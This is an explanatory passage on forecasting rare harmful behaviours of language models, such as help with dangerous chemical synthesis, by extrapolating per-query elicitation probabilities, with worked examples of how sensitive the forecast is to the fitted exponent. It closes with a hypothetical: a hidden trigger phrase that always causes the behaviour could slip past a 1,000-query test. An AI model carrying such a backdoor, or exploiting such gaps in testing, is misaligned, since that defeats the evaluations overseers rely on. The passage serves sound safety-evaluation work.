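An engineer can use the probabilities a model assigns to an answer's tokens to compute how likely a prompt is to produce that answer, even if it would appear only once in a billion attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea to estimate the probability of a specified behaviour, such as a harmful answer, for each test query. They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to the much larger number of queries that a deployed model receives.

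"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest probabilities of a query eliciting a given behaviour grow predictably with the number of queries. Its forecasts included behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, and covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests had used.

If p is a query's probability of producing the behaviour, more dangerous queries have a smaller −ln p. The extrapolation assumes that, among the most dangerous queries, the share with −ln p below a threshold L is proportional to Lᵃ for some constant a. With a thousand times as many queries, the smallest −ln p then falls by a factor of about 1,000^(1/a).

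Small errors in a can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁹. For the worst of a million queries, the forecast probability would be about 0.005 if a is 5, but about 0.00003 if a is 10. The engineer has to estimate a from the few most dangerous queries in the test.

The assumption fails altogether if the dangerous queries form a separate group. Suppose a hidden trigger phrase appears in one query in 100 million and always causes the behaviour. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, and the pattern among ordinary queries wouldn't reveal it. The engineer also has to name the behaviour in advance, so forecasting can't replace a bound that holds for every cost function. Forecasting can still catch known dangers that direct testing would miss, and it doesn't require a trusted base distribution.
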